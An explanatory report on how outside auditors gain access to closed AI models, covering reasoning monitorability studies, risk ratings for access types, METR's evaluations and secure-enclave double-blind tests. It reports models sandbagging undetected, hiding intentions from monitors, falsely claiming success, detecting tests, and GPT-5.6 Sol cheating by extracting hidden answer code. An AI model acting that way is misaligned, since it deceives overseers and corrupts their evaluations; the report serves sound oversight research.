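An outside auditor who is no more skilled than an adversary can learn more about a model only by seeing or knowing something the adversary doesn't. The developer of a closed model decides what extra access and information the auditor gets. It can provide only an ordinary customer account, or add internal documents and the model's raw reasoning, activations or weights. Auditors say they need much of this to audit properly, while developers worry that anything they show an auditor could reach a rival or a thief.

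### Why answers alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the auditors' case for more than black-box access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked almost entirely by asking the models questions and studying the answers.

An auditor who tests a model by trying inputs can cover only a tiny share of the possible ones, so the result depends on which inputs they think of. A model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the model's answers on the test cases and leave the flaw in place.

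Commercial models come with filters that screen their inputs and outputs. If a request for help with a weapon fails, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

Even when a black-box auditor finds a fault, they learn little about its cause. The developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may not fix the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, since language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

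White-box access lets an auditor search for failures systematically, with less guessing, because gradients show which changes to an input bring a failure closer. Researchers without this access to GPT-4 and Claude 2 designed attacks using the internals of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on those two models came from this method. Some look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

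An auditor with white-box access can also find evidence that a fault is absent, which no finite set of questions can establish. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal states whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. (The classifier might also simply be too weak to find the information.)

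Fine-tuning is another way to test a model. Several research groups have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples. A model that passes a black-box audit may therefore fail it after a little fine-tuning.

Cryptographic results show that even auditors with full access to a model's weights can't be sure of finding every behaviour someone has planted in it.

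Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with these materials can see where the developer took shortcuts and choose tests it hasn't run. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Charnock and colleagues' three-level scheme combines these materials with access to the model, but a company can easily grant one without the other.

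Black-box audits still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any informative audit needs. It carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the actual system behaves. That may be enough for a hiring tool that treats every application alike, but it is much less reassuring for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which can often detect when it is being tested.

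### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. They built 13 evaluations containing 24 test environments, and let the monitor see only the model's reasoning, only its actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking.

To score a monitor, the researchers needed to know what the model had done. In one evaluation, they set programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so a model that passed the tests must have cheated. In another, they added a hint to a question and measured how much more often the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor then had to detect the hint's influence.

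They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another.

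Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better overall than monitors that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally scored quite low when they had only actions or short reasoning, and doubted that anyone could rely on such monitoring to use future systems safely.

A better monitor doesn't easily make up for not seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that giving the monitor more time to think improved its score faster when it could read the reasoning. OpenAI also tried asking models afterwards whether they had done something "sketchy". The replies helped the monitor, but they helped less when it couldn't see the reasoning behind them. A black-box auditor would get only the replies.

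The advantage of seeing a model's reasoning varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions and had the least informative reasoning of the models tested. When broken tools made a task impossible, some models falsely reported success without any sign of the lie in their reasoning, probably because such a simple lie needs no planning. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to read.

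Secrecy limited this study too. Guan and colleagues wanted to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models, but they left out the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5 and 3 because Anthropic and Google provide only summaries of those models' reasoning, and OpenAI had no more access than a customer.

Actions may become a poorer guide as models do more of their thinking internally. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse overall than those that read reasoning. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the action-only score on one judgement task fell from 93% to 32% as the number of passes rose from four to eight. For a 2.6-billion-parameter model, the score on the same task rose from 96% to 99%, so extra passes don't always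 make actions less informative.

Some experimental models reason partly in lists of numbers and leave little or no text to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent studies in which probes of a model's internal states recovered more information than the corresponding text. In one of them, a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a model with a planted backdoor even when its output looked fine. An auditor of a model that reasons in numbers would learn little from its raw reasoning and would need access to its activations.

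### Asking a model to think aloud

An auditor who can't see a model's hidden reasoning might ask the model to reason step by step in its answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this substitute on six open and proprietary models.

Hidden and visible reasoning differed in consistent ways, such as how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, backtracked or planned its response. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which are the cases an auditor would most like to understand.

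The researchers then tested whether models could misbehave without the monitor noticing. One experiment involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew about the monitor, it sandbagged undetected 47% of the time in visible reasoning, which ordinary customers can get, and 8% of the time in hidden reasoning. Models avoided detection by not stating their intentions explicitly. They also concealed their use of hints better in visible reasoning.

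The 47% and 8% figures are for one model, which the paper gives as an example, so the gap may be smaller for the other five. But there is good reason to expect a gap. As OpenAI points out, visible output has to follow rules that don't apply to hidden reasoning, so a model has had much more practice at leaving things out when it writes for the user.

Asking a model for visible reasoning is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and sometimes exposes a problem. But an auditor who does this should describe the work as a black-box test, not as an examination of the model's reasoning.

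### How auditors propose to keep secrets

Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, but argue that other industries already deal with similar risks.

A developer could keep the model on its own server and let auditors send instructions to it, as Redwood Research recommends for a company's own staff. With a flexible enough interface, auditors could run any white-box analysis without being able to copy the weights. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and submit the code for the developer to run on the real one.

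It is hard to know exactly what such an interface reveals. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have the dispute settled, but they don't name a body to settle it.

Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors offer a legal precedent, since they sign confidentiality agreements, follow conflict-of-interest rules and answer to a regulator if they break either.

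Casper and colleagues think such measures could make auditors no riskier than a developer's own employees. Employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly hire them and gain what they know. The comparison is fair for one auditor and one employee, but auditors add their risk to that of the employees. An audit organisation that works for several developers also holds secrets from all of them, so it is a more attractive target than its size alone would make it.

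METR (2026) describes its policy of sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can question the findings before METR publishes them.

### RUSI's ratings

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to work out which risks each kind of access carries. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, though the report says it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. Google develops frontier models, so it has an interest in how people rate these risks. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would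 always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
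- **Jailbreak:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login details.
- **Access persistence:** access stays open after the evaluation ends, and someone exploits it.

The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks, but gives it its own column in the Access–Risk Matrix. The summary lists six types of access and the main text lists seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

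| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
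| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main way in, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and open to revision. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they describe didn't involve an evaluator.

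Hurel and colleagues give changing a model's internals four of their 13 "high" risk ratings, more than any other kind of access. They say that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, although they give configuration no "high" ratings. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, so white-box access is not the only kind that needs protection.

The matrix is too coarse for a developer deciding whether to show an auditor raw reasoning. It puts raw reasoning in the same row as final answers, summaries and token probabilities, so a developer can't tell from the row's "medium" rating for theft how much more leaked raw traces would help someone copy its model than the answers it already sells to everyone. OpenAI's distillation experiments are more informative on this question because they compared training on full traces with training on summaries.

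### From a risk to a safeguard

Hurel and colleagues list safeguards for each risk and say whether the developer or both sides should be responsible for them. Combining that list with the ratings gives this picture for an auditor who wants to look inside a model but not change it:

| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | High | Someone copies the weights or the design | Secure enclaves; no way to export files; logged sessions; staff screening; destruction of data afterwards |
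| Accidental exposure | High | Someone leaves the weights in a badly configured cloud folder | Tools that block leaks; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Reconstruction | Medium | Someone works out the developer's design methods | Interfaces limited to the agreed test; approval by need to know; a ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Medium | Knowledge of the internals helps someone target the safeguards | A time limit on testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
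| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone uses interpretability data to manipulate the model's behaviour | Vetting; access that depends on clearance; prompt reports of dangerous abilities |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Someone logs in to the research environment as the auditor | Several login checks; hardware keys; no more access than the work needs |

Meta's experience with LLaMA shows why accidental exposure is considered such a serious risk. In February 2023 the company distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The approval process could not stop the file from being copied once researchers had it.

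The matrix treats reading weights and reading activations as one kind of access, but its "high" rating for theft comes mainly from the danger that someone copies the weights. An auditor who reads activations through an interface on the developer's server never has a file of the weights, so developers could greatly reduce this risk by granting access to activations but not weights. They would still have to limit what the interface returns, since some combinations of internal data can reveal the weights.

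The safeguards hinder the audit. A ban on exporting data would confine auditors to the developer's tools, much as the SL5 draft would confine interpretability researchers. Logging every session lets the developer catch a thief, but it may also reveal the auditor's tests, which the developer could then train the model to pass. Audits inside secure enclaves are one attempt to protect both sides' secrets.

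Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical safeguards and divide most of the others between the developer and the auditor. Their list has no separate entry for model manipulation, even though the risk of it is rated "high" when auditors can change a model's internals. Under jailbreaks, the list does recommend fine-tuning only in an isolated environment, which would help. A developer could also give the auditor a disposable copy of the model, so that the auditor's changes wouldn't reach customers.

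### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues report that, where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal components and to versions without safety mitigations.

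The AI Act also requires these companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for their models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A company therefore has to open its model to evaluators while protecting it from everyone else, but the Code doesn't define how much access is appropriate. A cautious developer could offer token probabilities and call that sufficient, while an evaluator could ask for all the model's activations under the same wording.

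Hurel and colleagues don't settle on a definition of adequate access either. They recommend that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common names for the levels of access and then match the level to the purpose of each evaluation. Without this, they warn, countries may define adequate access differently. Developers would probably also prefer a single definition, as long as it wasn't the most demanding one.

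### How much assurance an audit can give

Access levels describe what goes into an audit, but customers and insurers mainly want to know how far to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express that degree of trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
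| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At every level, access should match the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. It could include model internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and interviews with staff. The access extends well beyond the model because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. A model that a company uses only internally can still do harm that no test of its public products would detect.

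To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also use an AI system to summarise or analyse material it won't share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, a problem customers already have with summarised reasoning. It would be safer if the auditor chose the summarising system and could check a random sample against the originals.

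Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that a finding may be out of date within days or weeks. Continuous automated monitoring could track the faster changes, but the auditor would then need ongoing access. The RUSI matrix lists access that continues after it is needed as a risk, so the developer and auditor would have to keep renewing it deliberately.

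Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more auditing. They are also among the people who know best what current audits miss, and they rate the best current practice at only the lowest of their four levels.

### What evaluators received in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR several things that customers don't get, which METR (2026) lists in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. They included the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered questions about its key safety claims and told METR about incidents involving the model inside the company. The list doesn't include weights or activations, so in RUSI's terms this was grey-box access with some internal information added.

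METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
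|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An evaluator who missed the cheating would have overestimated the time horizon by a factor of more than 20, which shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong if the evaluator can't tell how the model got its results. METR doesn't say how much of the cheating it could have caught without the raw reasoning, so we can't tell from the table how much that access helped. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

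To get access, METR had to sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and have OpenAI's communications and legal team approve the published account. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information, not to vet the conclusions, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

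METR found some of the model's bad behaviour reassuring because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. It might be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. METR says that no ordinary evaluation before release can rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

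For a review in March (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. For the May review, Anthropic provided a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's updated review.

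This outside-the-box access can reveal problems that examining the weights would miss. In a similar earlier exchange, reviewers' follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor. But the reviewers had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith. Anthropic's argument about automated research also relies heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Readers can't check that evidence, although METR tries to mark where its own conclusions depend on it.

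All these arrangements were voluntary, and the developer chose what access to include. An evaluator can't count on getting the same access again, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1. Independent researchers without such an agreement have only their customer accounts and whatever safe harbor the company offers.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. It does accept free model access and computing credit from AI companies, and it can do little to evaluate a closed model if the company refuses access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

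METR now proposes that developers also let it analyse their internal incidents and check whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. That would probably require the kind of training figures that OpenAI withheld from Redwood.

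## Testing a Google model inside secure hardware

Auditors also have secrets, mainly their test questions. An auditor who tests a closed model through the developer's interface reveals every question to the developer, and the questions could end up in the training data for the next model. The developer could instead give the auditor the model's weights, but few developers will. In 2026 Google and four other organisations tried putting both the model and the questions inside a secure enclave, so that neither side could see what the other had put in.

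Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a leaked benchmark to an exam the student has seen in advance, on which even a perfect score means little. The auditors were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions, and the non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft.

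*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Contracts can forbid a developer to keep the questions, but they can't prevent accidental leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that it is hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy from the company it is testing.

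### How an enclave keeps a secret and proves what it runs

A cloud company could read its customers' data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Secure enclaves protect against both.

Memory encryption keeps outsiders from reading an enclave's memory. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

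Attestation guards against false results. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave's software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to the user.

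The user also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report contains a public key that the enclave made when it started. The user encrypts data with that key, so only the enclave described in the report can read it.

Reproducible builds let people check which software a fingerprint belongs to. The developer publishes the source code and a way of compiling it that always produces the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then compile the code, compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. Not every user has to do this, because one honest person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the keys are secret.

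Users still have to trust Intel or AMD for the chip's lowest layers of software, which are closed. According to Trask and colleagues, cheating is still possible, but the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. The software inside the enclave must also be safe. If its makers left remote login switched on, an administrator could log in and change the program after the enclave had produced a valid attestation. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its programs have few or no ways to send data out.

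### Approving code without seeing all of it

All this protects one user from the cloud company, but a double-blind test also has to protect two users from each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could start an enclave with a short public program that takes in both balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each of them reads the program, checks the attestation and then uploads their balance.

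Evaluating an AI model is harder because the programs can be secret too. Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an auditor's code may reveal how the auditor grades answers. Neither side wants to approve a program it can't read, since the program could copy that side's data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues address this problem by breaking the secret code into small operations. A model's code consists mostly of ordinary mathematical steps, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which come from public software libraries. The valuable part is how Google combines them. Google can therefore black out parts of its code, and OpenMined's software checks that the hidden parts call only operations from an approved list. If nothing on the list can send data over a network, AVERI doesn't need to know what the hidden parts do. AVERI can black out parts of its own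 code in the same way.

### One evaluation from upload to result

An evaluation with PySyft has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
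4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their code and their private data.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on any hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on when they submitted the code.

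The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, alongside an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where a Google program ran the model and exchanged messages through a channel that stayed within the machine.

AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, produce hate speech or encourage self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, decrypted the model's answers afterwards and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the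 prompts or answers, and AVERI could not see the weights. Singapore's institute then ran a similar test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues explained how the test worked but published no scores for Gemini. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot.

The method should be especially useful when the test questions are themselves dangerous. A government that knows which biological facts matter most to a weapon-maker may not want to send a company questions about them. It could instead put the questions in an enclave and learn whether the model can answer them.

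### The trial run with Anthropic in 2024

OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run that used only public material. It used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret ones.

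| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unused AILuminate prompts; a private set from Singapore |
| Host of the enclave | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code | Both sides could read the evaluation code and the model's design | AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code |

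The 2024 team found that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run.

That remained the main problem in 2026, when legal agreements and code review took more effort than any of the hardware work. Participants in 2024 wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows people that a connection is secure without making them read certificates. The 2026 paper still describes this as a long-term goal.

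The rehearsal was better than the real test in one respect. Neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the cloud that hosted the enclave or the services that checked it. In the real test, in 2026, Google hosted the enclave, ran the services that checked it, and owned the model.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues list three weaknesses in the pilot, each of which required AVERI to trust Google. First, some of Google's code was not checked against the approved list, because engineers would have had to rewrite Gemini's software using only public libraries, which was too big a job for this project. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, the enclave's operating system has public source code, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the exact file, because the build needs Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

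The pilot therefore protected Google's weights better than it protected AVERI's prompts. Google could review AVERI's code and controlled the data centre that held the weights. AVERI had to rely on Google code it had not read, running in that data centre, and on an attestation that Google had verified. The guarantee requires the cloud company to have little reason to cheat, but here the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts.

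Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others come from the organisations that took part. No independent group has assessed the set-up. The authors deserve credit for stating these weaknesses plainly.

Even so, the pilot protected the auditor's prompts better than a contract alone would. Prompts that an auditor sends through the ordinary interface may reach the training data because someone forgot to delete a log. In the pilot, they could probably have reached Google's training data only if someone had built or exploited a way to get them out. That risk is much smaller, at least if the developer is careless but not dishonest. An auditor who suspects the developer of cheating would need reproducible builds, fully checked code and a cloud that the developer doesn't run.

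### People who can touch the machine

Memory encryption is weaker against someone with physical access to the computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the protection of current Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues could also forge attestations, so a computer with no protection could pass for an enclave, even one with Nvidia's confidential computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists all three chipmakers' protections among those the attack defeats.

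Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these enclaves. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must make sure they trust their cloud company. Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current chips, so the problem will last at least until customers replace those chips.

An auditor can't tell from a genuine signature where the chip is or who can open its case, so the choice of host matters more than the technology's reputation suggests. If the developer hosts the enclave, its staff might expose the auditor's questions. Hosting by the auditor puts the developer's weights at risk, and they are worth far more. A cloud company that favours neither side is the best choice, although most companies with enough of the right chips also build AI models or invest in companies that do. After the disclosure, some enclave operators began adding checks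 that a chip is in a known, secure building.

For many audits the remaining risk is acceptable. Opening a server in a well-run data centre takes a deliberate decision and probably leaves witnesses.

### Is it the same model that customers use?

An auditor also needs to know that the developer uploaded the right model. A dishonest developer could put a specially well-behaved version in the enclave and sell customers a different one. The seven steps don't check for this.

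Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, suggest that later versions could include one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how it might work. The developer and the auditor load the model, tests and code into an enclave, run the tests and publish the signed results in a public register. A customer can then verify that the model answering their questions passed the tests. The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves. Customers would need new proof whenever the developer changed the model.

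Beers and Toner raise another problem that secure hardware can't solve. OpenMined's procedure lets the developer refuse any test, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can withhold approval. They argue that lawmakers could require developers to accept important research, and that secrecy is no longer a conclusive excuse for refusing access. The claim about secrecy goes a little far for frontier models, given how much AVERI had to take on trust, but the excuse is certainly weaker than it was.

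Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain dangerous models. If a model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. It isn't clear that this would happen automatically, because the system takes the fingerprints as the software loads. In their own example, an administrator logs in afterwards and can change the program without changing the report.

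### Looking inside the model as well as testing it

The pilot tested the model only through prompts and answers, which is black-box testing with better privacy. AVERI did not see the model's activations, so it could not have told whether the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that an enclave disables debugging tools, so nobody can pause the program or watch it run. An auditor who wants to see activations therefore has to put the collection code in the program both sides approve.

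Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for this. It builds on work such as Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, which argues that auditors need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. The design lets an auditor do four things inside the enclave:

- record the model's activations
- add a chosen vector to the activations, to see how the behaviour changes
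- track which "experts", or specialised parts of the model, handle each token
- compute how much each part of the input affected the output

Software at the exit restricts and monitors what the auditor can take away. The developer's weights and the auditor's methods both stay secret.

Pour Demain tested part of this with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report running vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model needed eight Nvidia H200 chips.

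The interpretability tool worked, but the encryption slowed it more than it slows ordinary use. The main processor has to send the graphics chip hundreds of instructions to write one token. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool copies out activations with small programs that don't run during a replay, so it has to switch the recording off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the traffic each time.

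| How the model runs | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| With recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With recording off and the tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave added 6.7% to the time in normal use and 33.4% with the tool attached. Switching the recording off slows the model far more than the enclave does. The time goes up almost fivefold from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and most of that increase would happen without any encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to recover some of the lost time by leaving the recording on for the parts of the model that the auditor isn't studying. At a fifth of the normal speed, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about two days, which is short compared with negotiating a contract.

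No one is known to have run interpretability tools on a proprietary frontier model inside an enclave. GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the test had no secret to protect and no developer who might object. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from ICML 2026, proposes a similar system. It describes the hardware as ready for production and the interface for studying a model's internals as a design that still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

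The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the enclave has to cover a group of chips and the connections between them. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte and would need at least 13 chips like the one in the Gemini pilot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model's design.

### How much may leave the enclave

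Developers will approve this kind of audit only if the results can't give away the model. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, sets a strict limit for a related purpose. An AI auditor in an enclave reads a company's private files and answers questions about them, but only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information each, so with a limit of 40 questions no more than

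40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

can leak in a session. That isn't enough to reveal even one 256-bit encryption key. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking for example whether the code did what the paper described.

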